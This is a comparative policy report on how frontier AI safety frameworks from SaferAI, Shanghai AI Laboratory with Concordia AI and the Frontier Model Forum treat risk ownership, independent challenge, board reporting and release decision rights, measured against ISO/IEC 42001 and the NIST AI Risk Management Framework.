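# Risk governance requirements in the frontier AI frameworks of SaferAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory with Concordia AI, and the Frontier Model Forum

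## The four questions of risk governance and the documents compared

Risk governance is the rules that set who in an organisation decides about risks, who checks those decisions and who is answerable for them. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have worked under such rules for decades. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, began writing theirs only recently. Most of these rules are in safety frameworks, the policies that developers publish on catastrophic risks such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one example. Twelve developers had published such a framework by late 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

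Guidance on managing these risks has also come from SaferAI, a French non-profit; Shanghai AI Laboratory with Concordia AI, an organisation in Beijing; and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers. All three sets of guidance cover governance. Two broader documents from 2023, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also cover it and apply to almost any organisation working with AI. These two documents form the baseline, and a developer that already follows them would want to know what the frontier guidance adds on governance.

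### Four questions about one release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in two weeks. Late in testing, the model finds and exploits software flaws well enough to pass a warning level the company had set. The head of security is the risk owner for cyber misuse, the named person responsible for managing that risk, so she must strengthen the filters that block harmful requests and show that they work. A risk team that reports neither to her nor to the product managers reviews her results and asks whether her testers tried as hard to get past the filters as a criminal group would. This is independent challenge, the questioning of a risk decision by people who neither made it nor report to those who did.

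The company's board of directors also gets a summary every quarter, and any model past the warning level must go before the board before launch. Board reporting covers both regular risk updates and those triggered by a warning level. The last question concerns decision rights, the stated authority to approve, delay, stop or reverse the training or release of a model. In this company, the chief executive approves releases, the board can delay one, and the head of security can withdraw a model in an emergency.

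Any of these arrangements can fail while the others work. If there is no risk owner, the risk team can still object, the board can still hear about the objection, and the chief executive can still make a proper decision, perhaps to release the model on condition that the filters improve. But if three teams share the filters and all have other work, a month could pass without anyone working on the filters.

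A lack of challenge is harder to notice because the paperwork looks complete. For example, the head of security might report that the filters hold, the board might believe her and the chief executive might sign, all based on tests that her own staff ran with the launch date in mind. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), the SaferAI document in this comparison, argues that managers without separate risk advisers are likely to put deadlines and performance targets ahead of safety.

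The risk team may also object strongly, only for the chief executive, who has every right to decide, to overrule it. If nobody tells the board, the only body above the chief executive, it never learns that there was a dispute. This can happen without anyone concealing anything. Campos and colleagues point out that people at each level of management have incentives to pass on good news, so senior managers, who are one level below the board, may receive only a small fraction of the information they need.

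Finally, a company can have a diligent risk owner, a sceptical risk team and a well-informed board, but no rule about who can stop a launch. Concerns can then pass from person to person while the release goes ahead on schedule. Even a clear right to reverse a release is limited, because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, once it is published. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this irreversibility as a defining feature of open-weight releases. Open-weight developers therefore depend almost entirely on the right to delay or refuse a release beforehand.

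### The three lines model

Large companies often sort these roles with the three lines model, whose best-known version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors. The first line is the people who run the business and own its risks, here the head of security and the product managers. The second line advises and challenges them. It usually includes a central risk team that runs the risk process, supports and questions management, and prepares risk information for the board. The third line is internal audit, which independently checks whether the whole arrangement works and, in the usual corporate form, reports to the board. Audit is separate from advice because auditors have to check the advisers' work too. If the risk team helped design the filter tests and told the head of security that they were good enough, it cannot then give the board an impartial view of them. The risk team also needs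 the managers' cooperation every week, which gives it a reason to avoid embarrassing them.

Campos and colleagues divide the roles in much the same way. They want auditors to be free of peer pressure from the teams handling the risk, and they warn that without regular independent checks risk management can become "purely performative". They note that the New York Stock Exchange, like many other exchanges, requires listed companies to have an internal audit function. Private AI companies are not subject to such listing rules, so guidance on audit may matter more for them than for a bank.

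The model raises a difficulty about who may stop a release. A risk team that can veto a release takes part in the decision, so someone else has to challenge the veto, while a team without a veto depends on the chief executive or the board to act on its objections. Neither choice is obviously wrong, but guidance that recommends independent challenge without specifying decision rights leaves the choice open.

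### The publishers and their funding

SaferAI works almost only on AI risk management and is based in France, according to *Henry Papadatos*, a profile of its managing director on the OECD's AI site. A grant page on Manifund, a platform through which donors fund projects, says that SaferAI's backers are several institutions and private donors from the AI safety field, but that it cannot publish a full list. One publicly named backer is the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists a recommended $311,000 from him to SaferAI, of which $111,000 is a matching pledge, payable only if other donors also give. This suggests that AI developers do not fund SaferAI, though they cannot be ruled out without the full list.

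SaferAI is independent of AI developers, but it publishes ratings of their risk management and helps write formal standards. Campos and colleagues cite SaferAI's own 2024 analysis, along with one from another institute, when they argue that company policies depart from risk management norms without clear justification. SaferAI's standards lead co-leads a European project on AI risk management and edits an ISO/IEC specification on testing large language models, according to the AI Standards Hub's staff profile *James Gealy*. Ideas from SaferAI's proposal could therefore enter formal standards, which carry more force than a research paper.

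Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that also trains large models. It wrote its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise, meaning a business with a declared public purpose. The first version dates from July 2025, according to the laboratory's later risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), and a version 2.0 has followed. In *AI Safety in China #1*, the first issue of its newsletter, Concordia AI calls itself independent and states that no government or political group funds it or has ties to it. Tse and colleagues wrote their open-weight companion to version 2.0 as a joint project of Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese company that builds frontier models.

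The members of the Frontier Model Forum are the AI developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Our mission* states that members' fees fund it and their representatives make up its operating board. The Forum is a 501(c)(6) non-profit, the legal form that American tax law provides for business associations, although it states that it does not lobby. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives operating revenue of $3 million for the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before. The report also names the six board members, one from each firm, four of whom hold posts in policy or public affairs.

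The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* says that the Forum's advice on company safety frameworks draws "heavily" on the expertise of member firms, along with that of outside experts. To join, according to the Forum's *Membership* criteria, a firm must help fund the Forum for at least three years and show that it has safety reviews that may delay or suspend a model's deployment. The second condition touches on decision rights, but the criteria do not specify who inside the firm should hold the power to delay.

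None of the publishers is a regulator, but the label "civil society" fits SaferAI best and the Forum least, as the Forum's own mission statement lists civil society and industry as separate groups. Concordia AI might qualify alone, but the framework it shares with a state-backed laboratory falls somewhere in between. The differences in funding affect how to read the guidance. A practice the Forum recommends is probably acceptable to large developers, but it may not be very demanding. SaferAI's demands may go well past current practice, and no developer has necessarily agreed that they are workable. These are presumptions about incentives, and a particular recommendation can overturn them.

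### Five kinds of document

The documents differ in kind, as do their publishers. ISO/IEC 42001 is a certifiable standard. An organisation that adopts it can hire an outside body to audit it against the requirements, and can lose its certificate if it stops meeting them. NIST's framework is voluntary government guidance that lists outcomes for organisations to work towards and offers no certificate.

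SaferAI's document is a research proposal in which Campos and colleagues draw on practice in other industries to argue for a structure that AI developers should adopt. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI offer a model framework, close to a template, that developers can adapt into their own policies. The Frontier Model Forum's main text on the subject is *Components of Safety Frameworks*, an industry brief dated 8 November 2024. The Forum's *Publications* page lists it under issue briefs, separately from the technical reports, which cover putting frameworks into practice in more detail. It is fairer to compare the texts by the duties each would place on a developer that took it seriously than by their level of detail, since a brief is not meant to be as detailed as a standard.

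Company safety frameworks are the policies that the guidance is meant to shape, so they fall outside these categories. This report uses them as evidence of whether companies have adopted the guidance.

### How to tell whether a requirement is new

Each governance requirement in the three frontier documents falls into one of three classes:

- (a) it is already in the baseline's binding clauses or core outcomes;
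- (b) it appears only in the baseline's supporting guidance;
- (c) it appears in neither.

A hypothetical requirement that a developer keep a signed record of every release decision illustrates the three classes. The requirement is in class (a) if a binding clause of ISO/IEC 42001 or one of NIST's core outcomes already covers such records, even if its publisher uses new terms. It is in class (b) if the idea appears only in supporting material, such as NIST's Playbook of suggested actions. In that case the baseline includes the idea, but an organisation could follow the core text without keeping the records. Otherwise the requirement is in class (c).

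Generally worded clauses are hard to compare with specific requirements. A clause on assigning responsibilities for AI partly covers a requirement to name one senior manager for each catastrophic risk, but a company could satisfy the clause without naming anyone at that level. Only the more specific part of the requirement can then count as an addition. Class (c) also means only that a requirement is new relative to two documents about AI. Campos and colleagues take risk ownership from established corporate guidance and the audit committee from the law on listed companies, and they present this borrowing as a strength.

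A publisher can require a practice ("must", or "shall" in ISO's usage), recommend it ("should") or merely describe it. Campos and colleagues do all three in the SaferAI proposal, writing that development "must" stop if safeguards cannot reach the required level, that senior managers "should" have clear protocols for go/no-go decisions, and that a board "typically" has a committee concerned with risk. The last statement only describes how companies work, so a developer could agree with it and change nothing. Strong wording also does not make a text binding. The "must" in a research proposal binds nobody until a developer or a lawmaker adopts it, while a company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 can lose its certificate for failing to meet a "shall".

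## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires of management, auditors and risk decisions

ISO/IEC 42001 lists requirements for an AI management system. ISO (2023) defines this as the connected elements of an organisation that set its policies and objectives for responsible AI, together with the processes for achieving them. The system consists of people, documents and routine meetings, and requires no particular software.

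ISO/IEC 42001 shares its clause numbers, titles and core wording with ISO's other management system standards, such as those on quality and information security, according to the introduction to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), a national edition identical to the international text. Its clauses on leadership, audit and review therefore contain little that is specific to AI and nothing about catastrophic risk.

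### What a certificate attests

Salesforce's ISO 42001 certificates last three years, with a surveillance audit every year, according to the company's page *ISO 42001:2023*. *ISO/IEC DIS 42006*, Genorma's catalogue entry for the draft of ISO/IEC 42006, describes that standard as adding requirements for the outside bodies that audit and certify AI management systems.

The certificate attests that the company has the required processes and follows them, not that a model is safe. EY CertifyPoint, a certifier, stated on a quality management certificate it issued to Google that its assessors work from samples, so the certificate gives no assurance about how the organisation performs. The same caution seems right for AI certificates, since both kinds of audit examine a management system. For the developer whose model crossed a warning level for cyber misuse two weeks before launch, an auditor would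 check that the company assessed the risk by its own method and kept the records, but might never ask whether the testers tried as hard as a criminal group would.

The standard's binding requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. Annex A lists 38 controls, which are measures that hold a risk steady or change it. A company can leave out any of them if it justifies the choice in a document called the statement of applicability. Google Cloud's customer page *ISO/IEC 42001* notes that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Annex B gives advice on carrying out each control. A company must consider this advice but can depart from it without recording a reason.

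### Top management and the board

Clause 5.1 requires top management to ensure that the company has an AI policy and objectives that fit its strategy. Top management must also provide resources for the AI management system, build the system's requirements into ordinary business processes and support the staff who run it. Clause 5.2 requires top managers to establish the policy and have it communicated within the company. The policy must include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system. The company decides what to include in the policy about dangerous capabilities, and neither clause requires top managers to look at a particular model before its release.

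ISO/IEC 42001 defines top management and the governing body separately, so its requirements for top management do not always apply to the board. Top management is whoever directs and controls the organisation at the highest level. The governing body is whoever is accountable for the organisation's performance and conformance, such as a board of directors, a board committee or trustees. A note adds that some organisations, particularly small ones, have no separate governing body. If a start-up's founders are also its entire board, top management's duties fall on the board's members. Where directors oversee a chief executive, those duties fall on the chief executive and the other senior executives.

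The separate definition of "governing body" would have little purpose if "top management" included the board, although a literal reading could include it, since a board also controls a company at the highest level. No requirement in the standard applies to the governing body as such. Outside the definitions, the term appears only in background information on the AI policy.

Top management can also rank well below the chief executive. A company chooses the scope of its management system under clause 4.3, and if the scope covers only part of the company, top management means the people who run that part. A developer could certify only its cloud division, and the head of that division would then be the most senior person with any duty under the standard.

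### Roles, and whether each risk has an owner

Clause 5.3 requires top management to assign responsibilities and authorities for "relevant roles" and communicate them within the organisation. The only responsibilities it specifies are ensuring that the management system conforms to the standard and reporting to top management on the system's performance. One person can do both. The Annex A control on roles, A.3.2, is little more specific, since it calls for roles to be defined "according to the needs of the organization". Annex B suggests areas that may need defined roles, including risk management, safety, security and human oversight.

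None of this requires a named owner for each risk, and the standard never uses the term "risk owner". The closest requirement is in clause 6.2, under which a company planning how to achieve an AI objective must determine who will be responsible, what resources they need and when they will finish. If the developer in the example set an objective to keep its models from helping hackers, it would have to put someone in charge of it, most likely the head of security. But companies choose their own objectives, so one that set them only for accuracy and fairness could meet clause 6.2 without making anyone responsible for cyber misuse.

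### Risk assessment and the acceptance of residual risk

The clauses on risk have more substance. Clause 6.1.1 requires criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, which is close to setting a risk tolerance, and NIST maps its own outcome mentioning risk tolerance to clause 6.1. Under clause 6.1.2 the company must then do the following:

- assess what would happen to itself, to individuals and to societies if a risk materialised;
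- assess, where applicable, how likely that is;
- determine the level of each risk and compare it with the criteria;
- rank the risks for treatment.

Clause 6.1.4 requires a separate impact assessment that covers foreseeable misuse, and the company must take the results into account. Clause 8.2 requires a new risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever someone proposes a significant change. A new frontier model would presumably count as a significant change.

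A company therefore cannot properly conform while ignoring harm to society. But it sets the criteria itself, and the standard does not define a level of harm that every company must treat as unacceptable.

Clause 6.1.3 covers risk treatment, meaning what the company does about a risk. The company selects its options, determines the necessary controls, checks them against Annex A to avoid missing any, and writes a plan. It must then get "the designated management" to approve the plan and the acceptance of the residual risk, the risk that remains with the controls in place.

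This approval is the closest thing in the binding text to a decision right over risk, and the standard leaves open who holds it. Designated management need not be top management or independent of the people who want the release. In the example, the company could satisfy the clause by designating the chief executive, a risk committee or the head of the product awaiting approval. The company must keep records and communicate the necessary controls internally, but clause 6.1.3 does not require anyone to tell the board how much risk the company has accepted.

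Accepting a residual risk is also separate from approving a launch. Control A.6.2.5 calls for a deployment plan and for the company to ensure that "appropriate requirements" are met before launch. Only the advice in Annex B mentions sign-offs. B.6.1.3 recommends considering release criteria and the approvals needed at various stages, and B.6.2.5 gives management approval as one possible condition of release. If a system fails its evaluation criteria, Annex B advises the company to reconsider or manage the deficiencies. It also lists a rollback plan as an example of useful documentation.

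No clause or control gives a particular person the authority to delay, stop or reverse a release. A company that followed Annex B closely could well have serious release gates, but outsiders could not tell this from the certificate.

### Internal audit and management review

Clause 9.2 requires internal audits at planned intervals. The audits must determine whether the management system conforms to the standard and to the company's own rules, and whether the company has put the system into effect. The company must choose auditors and run the audits in a way that ensures objectivity and impartiality. It can hire an outside firm and does not need a permanent audit department.

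Audit results go to "relevant managers", which is a much weaker arrangement than the usual corporate practice of reporting to the board. The relevant managers may be the ones whose work the auditors examined. If the auditors found that nobody outside the head of security's team ever checks the team's tests, they could satisfy this part of the clause by reporting the finding to her. Top management would learn of it later, since audit results are a required input to the management review, though the clause requires only information on trends in them.

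The impartiality rule also covers auditors alone. No clause requires independent challenge of a risk assessment before the company acts on it.

The management review, in clause 9.3, is the main occasion on which top management must look at the whole system. The company decides how often to hold it. The required inputs are the following:

- the status of actions from earlier reviews;
- relevant changes in circumstances and in what interested parties expect;
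- trends in nonconformities (failures to meet a requirement), monitoring results and audit results;
- opportunities for improvement.

Clause 9.3 does not list risk assessments or accepted residual risks among the inputs to the management review. They may reach the meeting as monitoring results, but clause 9.1 lets the company decide what to monitor. The review produces documented decisions about improving or changing the management system. Top managers could meet every requirement of clause 9.3 without discussing the company's most dangerous model.

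### Reporting concerns

Control A.3.3 asks the company for a process through which people can report concerns about its role with respect to an AI system, at any stage of the system's life. The control itself is a single sentence, but the advice on it in Annex B is some of the most demanding governance text in the standard. The process should:

- offer confidentiality, anonymity or both;
- be open to contractors as well as employees;
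- have qualified staff with powers to investigate and resolve a concern;
- allow timely escalation to management;
- protect both reporters and investigators from reprisals.

A tester who thought the filters were weaker than the head of security had claimed could then raise the concern without going through her. But the escalation stops at management, and neither the control nor the advice provides a route to the board if the concern is that the chief executive dismissed a warning.

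### The companion guidance on boards and on risk

ISO/IEC 38507 offers guidance to directors, to whom ISO/IEC 42001 assigns no duties. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC 42001 describes ISO/IEC 38507 as guidance for members of a governing body on enabling and governing AI, and refers to it for considerations on writing an AI policy and on how much risk to take.

IEC (2023), the joint publisher, describes ISO/IEC 23894 as guidance on how to manage risks specific to AI and build risk management into an organisation's activities, and says any organisation can adapt this guidance to its own situation. The standard covers impact analysis and sources of risk in more detail than ISO/IEC 42001.

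Neither document adds a requirement to ISO/IEC 42001, which mentions them only in notes and other supporting text. Its list of references that can form part of the requirements has one entry, a standard on terminology. Both documents are guidance, so certifiers cannot certify against them. A developer can therefore hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if none of its directors has read ISO/IEC 38507.

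### Which frontier developers hold certificates

At least four frontier developers present themselves as certified to ISO/IEC 42001. Manfra (2024), Google Cloud's head of risk and compliance, announced its certification in December 2024. The certification covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app, according to Google Cloud. Anthropic (2025) announced its own in January 2025 and called it independent validation of its framework for identifying and mitigating risks. The certificate came from Schellman Compliance, a certifier accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. Anthropic also lists the certification on a support page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API.

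Microsoft describes a narrower scope, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* gives the broadest description. It displays a certification badge and refers to a management system covering the company's consumer and business products and its models, in its role as both producer and provider of AI. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table of audits for each product, has no ISO/IEC 42001 column, so it does not break that scope down by product.

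These scopes matter for frontier risk because some of the most important decisions are made before there is a product. A reader can probably learn little from an office assistant's certificate about who approved the training of the underlying model or who let staff use that model before release. OpenAI's wording comes closer to covering these decisions because it includes models.

### Editions and related standards in 2026

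The requirements have not changed since 2023. ISO lists the first edition as the published one and shows no revision under way. A European edition appeared on 18 March 2026, according to Standards.ie's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026). BSI, the British standards body, confirms in *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) that its requirements and guidance are the same as in the 2023 edition. ISO has also registered an early-stage project for a guide to implementing the standard, which would offer guidance rather than add requirements.

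The quality management standard for the EU's AI Act is EN 18286:2026, not the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation.

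## What the NIST AI Risk Management Framework asks for

NIST's voluntary framework lists outcomes that describe an organisation that manages AI risk well, and each organisation chooses which to pursue. NIST published the framework in January 2023 after working on it for 18 months with more than 240 organisations, according to its overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*.

### Four functions and 72 outcomes

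NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups the outcomes under four functions:

- Govern covers the policies, roles and culture on which the other functions rely.
- Map covers what a system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong.
- Measure covers testing the system and tracking its risks.
- Manage covers what the organisation does about those risks, including whether to go ahead with the system at all.

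For the model that proved good at exploiting software flaws, the company would map the risk by recognising that criminals might use the model, measure it partly through the tests of the model's filters, and manage it by strengthening the filters and deciding about the launch. Governing starts earlier, when the company decides who does each of these things. NIST expects most users to put Govern in place first and then move on to Map.

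The functions contain 19 categories and 72 numbered outcomes, which NIST calls subcategories. NIST words each outcome as a description of something already in place rather than as an instruction. It states that the framework's actions are not a checklist and that some organisations may choose only some of the categories. A developer could therefore truthfully say it uses the framework while skipping executive responsibility. The outcomes are still the core of the baseline, because a developer that took the framework seriously would pursue them.

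### Responsibility for risks and for decisions

Under Govern 2.1, the organisation documents roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for AI risk and makes them clear to all staff. This prevents the worst confusion, but each risk need not have a single named owner. The document could list the three teams that share the filters as jointly responsible.

Under Govern 2.3, executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI systems, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 lets the company designate any manager to accept residual risk. Because Govern 2.3 covers development, it applies to the decision to train a model, long before there is a product to launch.

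"Takes responsibility" could mean that executives make these decisions, or only that they answer for decisions others make. The second reading seems more likely, since NIST's suggestions for this outcome include delegating authority to each appropriate level of management. A company could probably let a product manager approve launches and still meet the outcome, if the chief executive accepts the blame when a launch goes wrong.

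None of the 72 outcomes mentions a board of directors. The introduction to Govern says that "governing authorities" can set an organisation's overall policies and risk tolerance, which may well mean a board, but no outcome calls for reporting to the board. The outcomes on communicating risk mostly concern people outside the company. Manage 1.4 covers documenting the remaining risks to customers and end users, and Manage 4.3 covers telling "relevant AI actors", including affected communities, about incidents. A company could as easily read that phrase to exclude directors as to include them.

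### Assessment by people who did not build the system

Measure 1.3 is the core outcome closest to independent challenge. It calls for regular assessments that involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both. A company can therefore meet it using only its own staff.

Whether these people qualify depends on what they worked on, regardless of whom they report to. A tester on the head of security's team who had no part in building the model would qualify, even though she reports to the person whose filters she is testing. The outcome requires only that such people be involved in the assessment. They need not lead it, and the company can act without answering their objections.

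An early draft tied this kind of review more closely to the decision to proceed. BSA, a software industry association, quoted the draft in its comments to NIST. Under the quoted text, an independent third party or experts who were not front-line developers should "ideally" evaluate whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks. In the final version, outside review informs testing under Measure, and the decision to proceed is a separate outcome under Manage. BSA asked NIST to give executives a role in go/no-go decisions on high-risk systems, and to add escalation paths and separate layers of independent review to Govern. Executive responsibility is now a core outcome, but escalation paths are only a Playbook suggestion.

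### Deciding to proceed and switching off

Manage 1.1 covers the release decision. It states that "a determination is made" about whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed, but it does not specify who decides. Read together with Govern 2.3, it makes executives answerable for the determination but gives nobody in particular the authority to approve, delay or refuse release.

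Two other outcomes come closer to a stopping rule than anything in Manage 1.1. Under Map 1.5, the organisation sets and documents its risk tolerances. Under Measure 2.6, it demonstrates that a system due for deployment is safe and that the remaining risk is within those tolerances. If the developer's tolerance required filters that stop nearly all attacks, a launch with weaker filters would contradict Measure 2.6, regardless of who approved it. However, the organisation sets its own tolerances, and no outcome prevents executives from raising them in the week before launch.

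Under Manage 2.4, an organisation should have working mechanisms to replace, disengage or deactivate systems that behave in ways inconsistent with their intended use, and the people responsible for doing so should know that they are. Of the five outcomes, this one is closest to a decision right, because someone must be responsible for switching the system off. NIST does not specify how senior that person must be or whether they can act without the chief executive's consent. The outcome also assumes that the developer still controls the system, so it is of little help once a model's weights are public.

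### What the Playbook adds

The Playbook is an online companion that gives background, suggested actions and questions for each outcome. NIST describes the suggestions as voluntary and says organisations can use as many or as few as they like. Because the suggestions are supporting guidance, a practice that appears only in the Playbook falls into class (b). Many of the corporate governance practices missing from the core outcomes are in the Playbook, so they are unlikely to have originated in any later framework.

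NIST's *Govern*, the Playbook chapter on that function, discusses boards in two places. Under Govern 2.1, NIST suggests policies that define AI risk roles for many positions, including boards of directors or advisory committees, senior management and AI audit functions. Under Govern 2.3, it notes that organisations "can establish board committees" for AI risk and connect them to the company's wider risk management. Neither passage specifies what information the board should receive, how often, or what would trigger a special report. One of the accompanying questions is whether the "board and/or senior management" took part in AI governance, so a company could answer yes even if no director was involved.

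The background to Govern 2.3 mentions that some organisations give a designated officer the authority, staff and budget to ensure that their AI systems perform adequately. It describes this practice without recommending it, and the officer's task is broader than questioning other managers' risk decisions. NIST's *Manage* suggests identifying the teams that will carry out the response to each high-priority risk. This is closer to risk ownership than anything in Govern 2.1, although it does not extend to identifying individuals.

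The Playbook's strongest guidance is on challenging decisions about AI systems. Its entry for Govern 4.1 describes three or more "lines of defense", an older name for the three lines model. It also describes effective challenge, in which experts question the main choices about how a system is built and used. These experts must have enough authority and standing to change those choices, which Measure 1.3 does not require. The entry's references include the US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk management, so the idea of effective challenge probably came from bank supervision.

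NIST suggests adopting policies that promote effective challenge through mechanisms "such as" the three lines, model audits or red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A company could choose red-teaming alone, without setting up a second or third line. NIST adds that the traditional three lines may be impractical for smaller organisations, whose leaders can build a strong risk culture by other means.

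Other suggestions address the reporting lines that Measure 1.3 leaves open:

- Govern 2.1 suggests managing development separately from testing, and notes that in some companies testers report through the risk function or directly to executives.
- Govern 2.1 also suggests policies to prevent conflicts of interest and to counteract market incentives that get in the way of risk management.
- Measure 1.3, in NIST's *Measure*, suggests checking that testers and overseers have enough independence, stature and resources to do their work.

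If the developer in the example followed these suggestions, people outside the head of security's staff would also test her filters, and someone would check whether the testers were free to report bad results.

Audit gets less attention. It appears as a role to define, one of the three lines, and one possible means of effective challenge. The suggestions under Govern 2 and Govern 4 do not give auditors a reporting line to the board.

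NIST suggests defining escalation paths inside and outside the organisation for staff with concerns, and protecting whistleblowers. The external path goes further than the advice in ISO/IEC 42001, where escalation ends with management. NIST put the suggestion under the outcome on staff training, so a reader interested in decision rights could easily miss it.

### The Playbook on stopping a release

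The Playbook is also more concrete than the Core about the decision to proceed. Under Govern 5.2, NIST suggests policies for approving, conditionally approving and disapproving the design, implementation and deployment of AI systems. A chief executive could use a conditional approval to allow the model's release only once the filters improved.

Under NIST's Map 1.5, go/no-go decisions can take feedback from stakeholders into account but remain independent of their "vested financial or reputational interests". Applied strictly, this would bar almost any executive with shares in the company from deciding alone. NIST does not explain how a company should achieve such independence. The suggested actions include setting a maximum tolerance above which the organisation will not deploy a system. The background adds that an organisation may consider a no-go decision if a system's risks are too hard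 to map.

NIST lists circumstances in which an organisation may need to deactivate a system after release, such as when risks exceed its tolerance, safeguards are beyond its capacity, or it cannot find a remedy for an impending risk in time. The suggested actions cover thresholds for switching a system off, a review of the causes afterwards, and criteria for returning a corrected system to service. NIST does not name who decides, either here or in Manage 1.1, which advises weighing risks against benefits.

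The Govern chapter comes closest to filling the gap with a question about who will receive concerns that a system no longer meets the organisation's ethical framework, and whether those people have authority to "modify, limit, or stop" its use. But the question is optional, as one that organisations "can document", and "no" is an acceptable answer.

### The Generative AI Profile

In July 2024, NIST published a profile that adapts the framework to generative AI. The profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or worsens, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and with cyberattacks. It overlaps only partly with company safety frameworks, because NIST limited it to risks for which evidence already existed and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems.

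The profile's suggested actions on governance are closer to the problems of a frontier release than most of the Playbook. NIST suggests that organisations:

- set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance and review them as part of go/no-go approval;
- prepare a test plan and response policy for weapons and cyber capabilities before developing highly capable models;
- plan how to halt development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk;
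- make sure that they can deactivate systems when necessary;
- arrange independent evaluations in proportion to the risks;
- define what oversight functions such as senior leadership, legal and compliance do at every stage of a system's life.

The halting plan matters most for decision rights because it covers development as well as deployment. A developer with such a plan would already have thought about stopping by the time the warning level was reached, rather than leaving the question until shortly before launch. But the suggestion is a single sentence and does not specify who would order the halt or who could lift it.

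The profile also suggests protecting whistleblowers who reasonably believe that the organisation is breaking the law or poses a "specific and empirically well-substantiated" risk to public safety. This is narrower than the Playbook's protection for insiders who report "perceived serious problems". The profile's wording might not cover a tester who has a well-founded suspicion about the filters but no data.

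The profile lists no suggested actions for Govern 2.3, the outcome on executive responsibility. NIST says the profile covers only some outcomes and may later cover more. The profile refers organisations to the Playbook, so the suggestion about board committees still applies to generative AI. All these additions belong in class (b) with the Playbook, and a plan for halting development would not be a new idea in a later framework.

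### The framework in late 2026

NIST says it is revising the framework and plans to update the Playbook afterwards. According to the framework's page, the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 tasked NIST with removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The 2023 text remains the basis for comparison for now.

The Action Plan's instruction would directly affect Govern 3, whose heading includes diversity, equity and inclusion, and Map 1.2, which refers to demographic diversity. Measure 2.12, on environmental impact, might also change. The five outcomes on roles, executive responsibility, outside assessment, the decision to proceed and switching off do not mention any of the three subjects. A revision limited to the instruction would not change them, although NIST could choose to revise more.

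The framework's name may change. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported in December that some agencies still used the old term. NIST has begun to use the new one in its bulletin of 2 November, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence.

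The bulletin announced a report on a May 2026 NIST workshop, attended by more than 400 participants, about how organisations handle attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse or malfunction. Future work includes creating resources to help model developers prepare for incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. This could eventually make Manage 2.4 more specific about who acts when a released system goes wrong, but it does not cover the approval of releases.

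## SaferAI: risk owners, a separate risk officer, audit and board oversight

Campos and colleagues want designated senior managers to answer for specific risks. ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework both let a company assign responsibility for AI risk without making any one person answerable for a particular risk. Campos and colleagues also want a risk officer who owns no risks, a board that oversees senior management, and auditors who report to a board committee. Most of this structure comes from banks and listed companies, and some comes from aviation.

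Governance is the last of the proposal's four components, after identifying risks, analysing them and treating them by putting safeguards in place. Like NIST, Campos and colleagues keep governance separate, on the grounds that AI has little regulation and its risk management is still young. They summarise governance as "who does what" and "who verifies how it is done", and divide it into six categories: decision-making, advice and challenge, culture, oversight, audit and transparency. They cover all six in about two pages, which give more of an outline of the organisation than instructions for running it.

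### Senior managers as decision-makers and risk owners

Senior managers make the decisions that create or reduce risk. Campos and colleagues list four practices for keeping those decisions orderly:

- designated senior managers are responsible for specific risks;
- a senior committee concentrates on risk decisions;
- go/no-go protocols give managers rules to follow;
- an escalation process allows quick decisions when the level of risk changes.

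SaferAI describes the owners and the committee as best practice in other industries, and writes that management "should" have the protocols and the escalation process. It says little about what goes wrong without each of these, but the model found two weeks before launch to be good at exploiting software flaws illustrates the risks. Without a named owner, three teams might each assume that another is fixing the filters. Without a protocol, managers might not decide what would count as a "no" until they have seen results they want to explain away. And if the risk committee meets once a month, the launch could happen between meetings unless someone can escalate the problem.

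The paper describes the risk owner's duty more strongly in some passages than in others. The executive summary calls the owner "personally responsible" for managing a risk, while the passages on decision-making and record-keeping use only "responsible". Both wordings appear in the first version, which Campos and colleagues posted on 10 February 2025, and in the later text, so the difference is probably loose drafting rather than a softening of the duty over time. SaferAI uses the strongest wording in its online summary of the paper, where it describes an individual "ultimately accountable" for the risk and calls this a simple practice that nobody had been discussing.

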